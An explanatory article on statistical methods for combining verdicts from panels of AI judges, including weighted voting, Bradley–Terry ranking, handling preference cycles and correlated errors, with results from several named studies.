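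An older rule called "surprisingly popular" voting also uses second-order information. Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for groups of people in which the majority may be wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The winner is the answer whose actual share of votes most exceeds its predicted share. Suppose 65 of 100 people think Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 85% of the group to agree. The other 35 know that it is Canberra, but expect 70% to say Sydney. On average, people predict about 20% for Canberra, but it gets 35%, so the rule picks Canberra.

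Ai and colleagues don't ask the models for predictions. They compute them from past answers, so that if model *j* has answered $a_j$, the prediction for model *i* is the distribution of *i*'s answers on other occasions when *j* gave that answer. With *N* models, the score of an answer *s* is its number of votes minus its predicted number:

$$\text{score}(s)=\#\{i:a_i=s\}-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P(A_i=s\mid A_j=a_j).$$

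Their own rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, has the same form but bases the predictions on the answers the other models did *not* give. If model *j* said yes, the rule uses the distribution of *i*'s answers when *j* says no. With more than two options, it averages over all the answers *j* didn't give.

On yes/no questions with shuffled options, Inverse Surprising Popularity and the older surprisingly popular rule both reduce to weighted votes. Inverse Surprising Popularity weights each model by its average rate of agreement with the others, while the surprisingly popular rule weights it by its average rate of disagreement. Accurate models agree with the others more often, so the surprisingly popular rule gives the most weight to the least accurate models.

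In an example from the paper, two models are always right and two guess. A model that is always right agrees with the others two thirds of the time on average, and a guesser half the time. When both guessers are wrong, a plain vote ties. Inverse Surprising Popularity then scores the right answer 1.33 and the wrong one 1, so it picks the right answer. The older surprisingly popular rule scores them 0.67 and 1, so it picks the wrong one. Across all questions, Inverse Surprising Popularity is right every time, the plain vote 87.5% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 75%.

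Ai and colleagues attribute the older rule's poor results to the models, which they expect to have weaker shared misconceptions than human crowds. The change in how the predictions are made seems a more important cause. The original rule works because someone who knows that Canberra is the capital can predict that others will get this particular question wrong. An average over thousands of past answers can't supply that prediction because it contains no information about Australia.

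The paper's main theorem compares the rules by the correct answer's expected advantage. An answer's advantage is its number of votes minus *N/K* under a plain vote, and its score under the other two rules. If the models are conditionally independent and none does worse than guessing, the expected advantage is largest under Inverse Surprising Popularity, followed by a plain vote and then the surprisingly popular rule, though ties are possible. The inverse rule's lead over a plain vote shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*K* as the number of options, *K*, grows.

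A larger expected advantage doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. On a yes/no question with three models, Inverse Surprising Popularity gives each model a weight between one half and one, so any two models outweigh the third. The rule therefore always returns the majority's answer, even though its expected advantage is larger than a plain vote's. For the 90%, 80% and 60% judges above, both methods are right 87.6% of the time, whereas log-odds weights are right 90% of the time.

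With four models, the rule can break two–two ties but cannot overturn a three–one majority, though better tie-breaking can still improve accuracy considerably. Ai and colleagues simulated four independent models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on 10,000 yes/no questions. A plain vote with random tie-breaking got 85.1% right, Inverse Surprising Popularity 90.5% and Optimal Weight with the true accuracies 91.4%. The surprisingly popular rule, which breaks ties the opposite way from Inverse Surprising Popularity, got 79.9%. With ten options per question, a plain vote got 95.5% and Inverse Surprising Popularity 96.5%.

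### Tests on preferences, exams and health calls

For tests of Optimal Weight on real data, Ai and colleagues estimated the models' accuracies in two ways, neither of which uses the answer key. OW-L finds the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement between models, much like the calculation with three judges. OW-I treats the output of Inverse Surprising Popularity as a provisional answer key and scores each model against it.

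The experiments used three datasets. In UltraFeedback (56,380 questions after filtering), the models choose the better of two replies. MMLU (109,820 questions) consists of four-option exam questions. The third dataset comes from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that makes automated health calls to pregnant women and new mothers. The models were given ten weeks of call records for each of 11,785 women and predicted whether she would listen to the next call for at least ten seconds. The table shows accuracy in percent for a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4.

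| Rule | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.25 | 88.26 | 84.60 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.08 | 90.10 | 85.49 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Optimal Weight (OW-L and OW-I) | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

The gains over majority voting are small but unlikely to be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, Optimal Weight corrected 2,545 of majority voting's errors and introduced 1,727 new ones. On MMLU, the best single model beat every rule, but identifying that model with certainty would have required an answer key.

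Ai and colleagues also replaced some or all of the four models with weaker ones from the same families, which gave 16 panels per dataset and 48 comparisons in all. OW-L beat majority voting in 47 of them, and OW-I and Inverse Surprising Popularity each beat it in 46.

The estimated accuracies can make a large difference to the score. The largest gain, 14.2 points, came on an ARMMAN panel of Phi-4 and three weak models, where OW-L scored 84.30% and majority voting 70.10%. OW-I scored 68.53% on that panel, below majority voting. OW-L scored exactly 84.30% on all four panels that combined Phi-4 with GPT-3.5, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them, so Phi-4 probably had enough weight to decide the answers alone. Without an answer key, a user would have little basis for choosing between OW-L and OW-I.

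The results also show the assumptions don't hold exactly. With truly optimal weights, extra models cannot lower expected accuracy, because the rule can ignore them. But when Ai and colleagues combined all eight models, OW-L's accuracy fell from 73.66% to 72.44% on UltraFeedback, from 90.37% to 88.49% on MMLU and from 85.78% to 85.10% on ARMMAN.

Errors on MMLU were clearly not independent either. At least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option on 13,886 questions, or 12.6% of the set. If each model were wrong on 20% of the questions, independent and evenly spread errors would coincide in this way on only about 7%. That 20% is a high assumption for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, which were wrong on about 10%. On these 13,886 questions, majority voting got 17.2% right, Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.7% and Optimal Weight 24.8%.

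The surprisingly popular rule did worse than majority voting on all 16 MMLU panels, as the theorem suggests, but better on 15 of the 16 UltraFeedback panels. The UltraFeedback result is odd because two rules that break ties in opposite directions shouldn't both beat majority voting. Yet when Phi-4-mini replaced Phi-4 in the strong panel, the two rules scored 72.07% and 72.09%, while majority voting scored 69.89%.

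Position bias is a likely explanation. GPT-3.5 chose option A on 76% of the ARMMAN questions, and Ai and colleagues report position bias among the weaker models on the other datasets too. Both rules subtract each answer's expected votes, so they discount an option that models often choose merely because it comes first. Some of Inverse Surprising Popularity's gain on UltraFeedback may therefore come from correcting this bias rather than from differences in the models' accuracy.

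### Weights that depend on the question

A model that is good at programming may be poor at history, so a single weight per model can be too crude. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) train GPT-2, a small language model, to read each question and help combine the judges' votes. For a yes/no question, GPT-2 estimates the probability that the true answer is yes. Each judge also has two skill numbers, which are its chances of voting yes when the answer is yes and no when the answer is no. In a variant called SkillAggregation-X, these skills also depend on the question's text.

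Training needs no correct answers because the system learns to predict the judges' votes. If most judges are better than chance, the hidden yes/no probability that best predicts their votes should track the correct answers. A penalty pulls the estimates of every judge's skills towards chance level, which keeps overconfident judges from dominating.

The method reaches a verdict by combining GPT-2's estimate with the votes, as in the log-odds rule. If GPT-2 gives yes a probability of 30%, the prior odds of yes are 0.43. Yes votes from two judges with accuracies of 80% and 60% multiply these odds by 4 and 1.5, raising them to 2.57, which is a 72% probability of yes.

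Sun and colleagues tested the method on spotting made-up content in dialogue (HaluEval), judging whether answers are true (TruthfulQA), and predicting which of two replies people prefer (Chatbot Arena). Each cell below gives accuracy in percent for eight to ten small judges (7 to 8 billion parameters), then for five larger ones (about 70 billion).

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | Chatbot Arena |
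|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 76.2 / 80.8 | 67.5 / 83.6 | 63.9 / 70.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 76.8 / 80.9 | 67.8 / 84.1 | 64.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-2 trained on majority votes | 78.8 / 83.0 | 67.3 / 82.4 | 63.8 / 70.5 |
| SkillAggregation-X | 81.1 / 84.8 | 68.8 / 84.6 | 64.4 / 70.7 |

The method gains about four to five points on HaluEval and at most 1.3 on the other two. On HaluEval, GPT-2 beats the majority even when trained only on the majority's verdicts, so more than half of the gain may come from GPT-2 acting as an extra judge that spots made-up replies itself. For small judges on Chatbot Arena, the much simpler Dawid–Skene method does better.

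The method also needs plenty of data, and with only 1,000 examples it didn't reliably beat majority voting. Sun and colleagues still used some correct answers, with 250 labelled examples per task to choose settings. Those labels could also give a rough direct estimate of each judge's accuracy, with a standard error of about two percentage points for a judge that is right 90% of the time. Ordinary log-odds weights could then be calculated from these estimates.

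Position bias also affected these results, as some of the small judges on Chatbot Arena consistently preferred the first reply. When Sun and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judgements, the accuracy of majority voting with the small judges rose from 63.9% to 66.3%, three times the gain from Dawid–Skene without this correction. With the correction, SkillAggregation-X reached 66.9%, but a simple average of the judges' probabilities reached 66.8%. Showing both orders doubles the number of judgements, but on this task it improved accuracy more than any of the weighting methods did.

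## Ranking from judges' pairwise comparisons

Weighting by accuracy suits questions with a fixed list of options, one of which is correct. Summaries of an article are rarely right or wrong, so a judge can at best say which of two is better. The ranking must then come from many pairwise comparisons, some of which contradict each other, and often no judge has compared every pair.

### One score per item

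The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a score $s_i$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A gap of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A program looks for the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If A beats B in 73% of their comparisons and B beats C in 73% of theirs, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody compared them. Counting wins gives no such prediction, and it overrates an item that met only weak opponents. But when every pair meets equally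 often, both methods rank the items in the same order.

The formula has no place for differences between judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number $\gamma_k$ for each judge *k*, which sets how sharply that judge responds to differences in quality:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

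With a quality gap of 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better answer 88% of the time, while a judge with γ = 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. A judge with γ = 0 chooses at random.

This extends the log-odds weights of the previous section. If we know that two answers differ by 1 but not which is better, a verdict from judge *k* shifts the log-odds by $\gamma_k$, so one judge with γ = 2 balances ten opposing judges with γ = 0.2. Unlike in the previous section, a judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the answers. The judge with γ = 2 is right 98% of the time when the gap is 2, and 62% of the time when it is 0.25.

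### Estimating scores and judges together

The verdicts themselves contain information about the judges, so the method needs no human labels. Suppose two judges compare items A, B and C many times, with these results:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 88% | 88% | 98% |
| Judge 2 | 55% | 55% | 60% |

In log-odds, judge 1's preferences are 2, 2 and 4, and judge 2's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Both fit the same evenly spaced scores, with a γ ten times as large for judge 1. Real verdicts are noisier, so a program adjusts all the scores and γ's together to make the verdicts as probable as it can. A judge whose verdicts follow the emerging order gets a larger γ and so more influence on the scores. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to that order, its γ falls towards zero.

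The verdicts determine only the products $\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)$. Doubling every score gap and halving every γ leaves every probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every score. Xu, Tan and colleagues therefore require the scores to sum to zero and the γ's to have a geometric mean of 1. In the example, this gives γ's of 3.16 and 0.32 and scores of 0.63, 0 and −0.63. A judge's γ is so defined relative to the other judges on the panel and would change if another judge joined.

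Changing the sign of every score and every γ also leaves the probabilities the same. The method rules this out by requiring positive γ's, which amounts to assuming that the panel as a whole prefers better answers. If most judges preferred worse ones, the ranking would be reversed, as it would with the Dawid–Skene method. A high γ means a judge's verdicts closely follow the fitted order, whether or not that order is correct.

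### What averaging the judges hides

Fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts treats every judge as the same average judge. If the two judges in the table supply equal numbers of verdicts, A beats B 71.5% of the time overall, B beats C 71.5% of the time, and A beats C 79% of the time. Under the model, the score gaps that produce the two 71.5% rates add up to a gap at which A would beat C 86% of the time. No set of scores therefore fits all three rates, however many comparisons are collected.

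Xu, Tan and colleagues simulated verdicts from judges of unequal reliability and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores. The judge-aware model's intervals contained them about 95% of the time. The ordinary model's intervals contained them less often, and the rate fell as comparisons were added because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

Every simulated judge was equally likely to see any pair. The ordinary model then still finds the right order with enough comparisons, because a better item wins more of its comparisons under any mixture of judges with positive γ's, but it misestimates the gaps between scores. When judges see different pairs, the order can also be wrong. Suppose the true scores are 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. If a judge with γ = 2 compares only A with C, A wins 88% of the time, and if a judge with γ = 0.2 compares only B with C,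 B wins 60% of the time. The ordinary model then ranks A above B. The judge-aware model can correct this only if the two judges also compare some of the same pairs, because otherwise there is no way to tell that the second judge is less sharp.

Reading the judges' probabilities instead of their verdicts doesn't solve the problem. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so a program can record that a judge leans 95% towards A. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, show that fitting the ordinary model to all the judges' probabilities gives the same scores as averaging the probabilities first. If the judges compare every pair, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each item *i*,

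$$\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\bar p_{ij}-\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)=0,$$

where $\bar p_{ij}$ is the judges' mean probability that *i* is better than *j*. The individual judges have dropped out of the equation. One judge at 95% and another at 55% have the same effect as two judges at 75%, although the first pair may consist of a sharp judge and a judge that is nearly guessing. The remedy in this paper, called BT-σ, is to divide the gap by a number for each judge, which is the same as multiplying by γ.

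### Ranking models

Xu, Tan and colleagues give each model one score, whereas Qian and colleagues give each answer its own score. A ranking of models doesn't identify the best answer to a particular question.

The difference also changes what γ means. Suppose one model writes the better answer to 70% of questions. A perfect judge of answers prefers that model 70% of the time, which looks like moderate sharpness. A judge that only likes the model's style might prefer it 90% of the time. For the same gap between the models, the log-odds are 0.85 for the perfect judge and 2.20 for the second, so the second judge gets a γ more than twice as large.

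For their main test, Xu, Tan and colleagues collected comparisons of 45 models by 18 judges. They fitted both methods to random subsets of the judges and comparisons, then checked how closely the scores correlated with the same method's scores on the full data. The judge-aware method needed fewer comparisons to reach a given correlation, most clearly when judges or comparisons were scarce. But this test only measures how quickly a method's scores stabilize, which can happen even if the ranking is wrong.

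In a smaller test with two judges the researchers had classed as good and six they had classed as weaker, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with the full-data scores from 0.83 to 0.92. This comparison favors the judge-aware method, which also produced the full-data scores. The two good judges, both from Moonshot AI, received the highest γ's (3.51 and 2.91), and a version of DeepSeek-R1 received 0.05. Qwen3-235B, one of the six classed as weaker, received 2.84.

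On Chatbot Arena data for 20 models and ten AI judges, the judge-aware ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking fitted to human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary model. Three swaps of neighbouring models would produce a correlation of 0.996. The judge-aware ranking puts GPT-4 first, while the ordinary one puts it third behind two Claude models. However, the judge-aware scores of GPT-4 and Claude-v1 are 0.728 and 0.725, each with a confidence interval of about ±0.21, so first place is very uncertain.

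Xu, Tan and colleagues also count narrower confidence intervals as a benefit of their method. On the Arena data, the average width falls from 0.278 for the ordinary scores to 0.264 for the judge-aware scores. But the judge-aware scores span a smaller range, 1.31 compared with 1.93, so their intervals are wider relative to the differences between models.

### Ranking answers

Qian and colleagues tested eight small judges, with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, on two datasets with human scores. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. Every judge compared every pair in both orders. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

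| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry on verdicts | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-σ on verdicts | 0.483 | 0.602 |
| BT-σ on probabilities | 0.505 | 0.598 |

On SummEval, replacing averages with Bradley–Terry scores raises the correlation by 0.04, and weighting the judges adds another 0.01. A single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reaches 0.504 with the ordinary model. The full panel does worse than this without judge weights and about equally well with them. As with log-odds weights, most of the benefit comes from limiting the influence of weak judges.

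These results don't show that discrimination is the right way to describe an unreliable judge. An older model, Crowd-BT, assumes instead that an unreliable judge reports the wrong preference at some fixed rate, however obvious the difference. On SummEval, Crowd-BT and BT-σ both scored 0.484 when using only verdicts. BT-σ scored higher when using probabilities, which Crowd-BT doesn't use.

A judge's weight tracks its consistency more closely than its accuracy. On SummEval, the weights correlate at 0.72 with each judge's agreement with people and at 0.90 with how rarely its preferences form cycles. If a judge always prefers the longer summary, its preferences never form a cycle, and they may well match the panel's ranking. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a bias from good judgement if most judges share it.

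### Ratings on small datasets

Judges often give ratings, such as 4 out of 5, instead of comparing pairs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, applies the same idea to ratings by borrowing a model from educational testing. Each answer *i* has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and each judge *j* has a sharpness $\alpha_j$ and a threshold $\beta_{j,k}$ for every rating *k* above the lowest:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ rates answer } i \text{ at } k \text{ or higher})=\sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{j,k}).$$

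The thresholds allow for lenient and severe judges. For an answer of average quality (θ = 0), a judge whose threshold for a 4 is −1 gives at least a 4 with probability 73%, while a judge whose threshold is 1 does so with probability 27%. A 4 from the second judge is therefore stronger evidence of quality. This addresses the problem that one judge's 7 may be another judge's 4, provided the program has enough ratings to estimate the thresholds.

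On a five-point scale, AGORA's model needs five numbers per judge, whereas a Dawid–Skene error table has 25 cells. With only 50 SummEval summaries, 86% of those cells have fewer than five observations. AGORA also assumes that a judge's sharpness is near zero unless the ratings clearly indicate otherwise, which limits the influence of uninformative judges.

Ahn tested a panel of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models on SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, a set of English–German translations. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings, first for the full dataset and then for random subsets of 50 items.

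| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.521 / 0.526 | 0.672 / 0.668 | 0.416 / 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 / 0.529 | 0.695 / 0.678 | 0.423 / 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 / 0.550 | 0.705 / 0.696 | 0.426 / 0.409 |

With only 50 items, AGORA keeps most of its advantage over the mean rating, whereas Dawid–Skene loses most of its advantage. AGORA's advantage also depends on the panel. Across 30 randomly chosen panels, with 50 items each, it beat the mean by only 0.008 on SummEval and 0.003 on Topical-Chat, and tied with it on WMT22. The judges on most of those panels were presumably evenly matched enough for a plain average to work well.

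AGORA's gain over the mean grows as the judges become more uneven in quality. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the mean's correlation on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54. A user can check for unevenness in advance by calculating each judge's average correlation with the others and how much these averages vary. On 60 random panels, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.73 with AGORA's gain over the mean on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat.

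### When a judge's preferences form a cycle

All these models give each item one score, so they assume that a judge who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will also tend to prefer A to C. Suppose five judges compare three summaries, A, B and C. All five prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and three prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle. Judges with consistent rankings can sometimes produce a majority cycle, but here at least two judges must have cyclic preferences themselves, because at least two prefer both B to C and C to A, and everyone prefers A to B.

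The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives B and C the same score and A a score 0.85 higher. It predicts that A beats B 70% of the time (the judges said 100%), that A beats C 70% of the time (they said 40%) and that B beats C 50% of the time (they said 80%). Weighting the judges differently can reduce the influence of those whose preferences form a cycle, but no value of γ can make the model give all three preferences in a cycle a probability above 50%.

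*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles occur. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares answers to varied instructions. They saw each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever models it compared. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. Both judges are old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

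Part of the cause is position bias. On over 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences sometimes formed cycles even when all three stayed the same in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that a judge may then be applying several criteria. If the judge prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria, then accuracy, clarity and brevity can produce a cycle just as three voters can, without any single verdict being a mistake.

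Published cycle rates can differ greatly because researchers count different things. Hu, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each of a set of programming problems and found at least one cycle on 64% of the problems (*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*). Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so if each set independently had a 1% chance of forming a cycle, 70% of problems would have at least one. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a cycle of any length. If a judge ranks ten answers perfectly except that it prefers the last to the first, all ten belong to a cycle, although only 8 of the 120 sets of three form one.

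### Fewer cycles from the same judge

Averaging a judge's preferences over both orders of each pair reduces cycles if the judge is good enough. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found 17% to 44% fewer cycles than when each pair appeared once in a random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles became slightly more common, because averaging left many of its preferences near 50%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

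Even when the answers are shown in a single order, a judge assigns probabilities to several possible verdicts. A judge asked for a rating might give 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, but evaluators usually record only the 7. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the mean over all possible verdicts was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 settings. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9 without first explaining its reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy from 84% to 88% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known human preferences. The most likely ratings tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 72% of those ties.

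Comparing mean ratings can never produce a cycle, because each answer has a single number. A cycle can occur if a program instead uses the same rating distributions to pick the answer that would probably get the higher rating. Suppose a judge's rating of A is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, its rating of B to be 1, 6 or 8, and its rating of C to be 3, 5 or 7. All three means are 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the two kinds of comparison were almost equally accurate, so a program can avoid these cycles by comparing means without losing much accuracy.

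A third approach changes judges' training data. Yu and colleagues collect a larger model's verdicts on many answers to each question and find groups of answers linked by cycles. Within each group, they rank the answers by total wins and discard every verdict that contradicts the ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data. A small judge trained on the remaining verdicts placed 50.5% of answers in cycles, compared with 64.3% for one trained on all the data. Its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so making a judge more consistent may not make it much more accurate.

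### Tournaments between models

When the goal is to rank models, averaging over many questions removes most cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the average preferences between 20 models. The sizes of the preferences still didn't quite fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were level when compared with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

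Such small discrepancies matter when a benchmark compares every model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. When each of the 20 models was used in turn as the opponent, only four models held the same position in all 20 rankings. Xu, Ruis and colleagues instead compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results.

With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, and the number of model pairs in the same order as on Chatbot Arena from 173 to 177 out of 190. Correcting for length had a much larger effect, since without it the fixed-opponent ranking matched only 155 pairs.

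In a full tournament, a new model is compared with every model already on the list. The paper proposes a version that needs fewer comparisons, in which each result determines which model to compare it with next, much as in a binary search. Placing a new model among 20 others takes five comparisons instead of 20, and the resulting rankings were nearly as good.

### Forcing an order, leaving pairs open or drawing lots

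Averaging over questions is no help when the goal is to rank a few answers to a single question, and the cycle among the three summaries remains. Different methods handle the same votes (A over B by 5–0, B over C by 4–1, C over A by 3–2) in very different ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A first, B and C tied |
| Deleting the fewest conflicting votes | A, B, C |
| Partial order | A above B, C unplaced |
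| Maximal lottery | C 56%, A 33%, B 11% |

Hu and colleagues' method, PGED, adds up the judges' votes for each preference, then removes preferences until no cycles remain, trying to keep the total weight removed as small as possible. Here the order A, B, C contradicts four votes, and the next best order, C, A, B, contradicts six. When the weights are vote counts, this is the Kemeny rule. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so PGED uses a faster approximate search. Hu and colleagues prove that, with enough judges, the method very probably recovers every preference in the true order if the jury theorem's conditions of competence and independence hold for each pair.

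The method was tested on choosing the best of ten answers generated by Qwen2-72B across five benchmarks. With three small judges, deleting conflicting preferences raised the average score from 54.9 to 57.0. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, deletion scored 55.0 and Bradley–Terry 53.9. Deletion's lead came entirely from the programming benchmark, HumanEval, where it scored six points higher, and Bradley–Terry was slightly ahead on the other four benchmarks combined.

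A forced order puts C last without showing that this overrules three of the five judges. A partial order can show this, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others open. Leaving only the closest pair open isn't enough, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C, whatever the judges said about that pair. Any two of the three majority preferences contradict the third in this way, so a partial order can keep only one of them without overruling a majority. The obvious one to keep is the unanimous preference for A over B, which leaves C unplaced, so an overseer can see that C needs a closer look.

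SPA, which Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun published in 2025, produces partial orders by abstaining on disputed pairs. In the test by Hu and colleagues, it scored 53.9, about the same as majority voting (53.7) and below PGED. But that test required one best answer to every question, so it gave no credit for abstaining.

The maximal lottery, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for training, gives the most probability to C, the answer that the forced order puts last. When comparisons are weighted by margin, each answer's probability in a cycle of three is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, so C gets 5/9, A gets 3/9 and B gets 1/9. B gets little probability because A beats it so heavily, and this helps C, because only B beats C.

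The lottery is a poor way to choose an answer to a question of fact. Suppose one true order exists, all six orders are equally likely in advance, and each judge is independently right about each pair 70% of the time. Given these votes, A is the best answer with probability 82%, C with 14% and B with 4%, so always choosing A is right 82% of the time, while the lottery is right only 36% of the time. The case for a lottery is stronger when the cycle comes from a real conflict between criteria or tastes, because then there is no true order to recover, and always giving the same answer would overrule the same majority.

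## When judges make the same mistakes

The weights in the last two sections come from each judge's accuracy or consistency. They don't show whether two judges that agree reached the answer separately or made the same mistake. If most judges on a panel make the same mistakes, a large majority may be little better evidence than a single vote.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose we record a 1 each time a judge is wrong and a 0 each time it is right. The correlation between two judges' records, written φ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 18%, φ is (0.18 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43.

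When errors are correlated, nearly all the judges are right on some questions and nearly all are wrong on others. The variance of the share of judges that err captures this. If each judge's record has variance *v* and the average correlation between pairs is φ, the variance of that share in a panel of *k* judges is

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big(kv+k(k-1)\varphi v\big)=\frac{v\,(1+(k-1)\varphi)}{k}.$$

For *n* independent judges it would be *v/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

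$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish published this formula in 1965 for surveys in which people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies it to a panel of nine AI judges. Their average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so they had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five of these judges averaged 1.96. At this level of correlation, no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.391 = 2.56.

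The effective number of votes doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. Nine judges that guess independently count as nine effective votes, while nine copies of a judge that is right 95% of the time count as one. The number helps to estimate the benefit of adding judges of the same kind, but choosing a panel to maximise it could select poor judges.

### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli's panel consisted of nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. For each item, 100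 people had chosen a label, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct. Another test used 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the first row.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
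| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights based on correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The panel matched the best judge on MNLI and did worse than the best judge on the other three datasets.

The last row estimates how accurate the majority would be if the same judges erred independently. For the NLI datasets, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. Within each group, Kohli counted how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label. A simulation then used these counts to draw nine independent votes for every item, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The real panel's majority was less accurate than the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI.

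Dawid–Skene and accuracy weights recovered at most 11% of this shortfall, even though Kohli calculated the accuracy weights from the correct labels. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so weights proportional to accuracy hardly differed from equal votes. Weights based on the correlations between judges recovered 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

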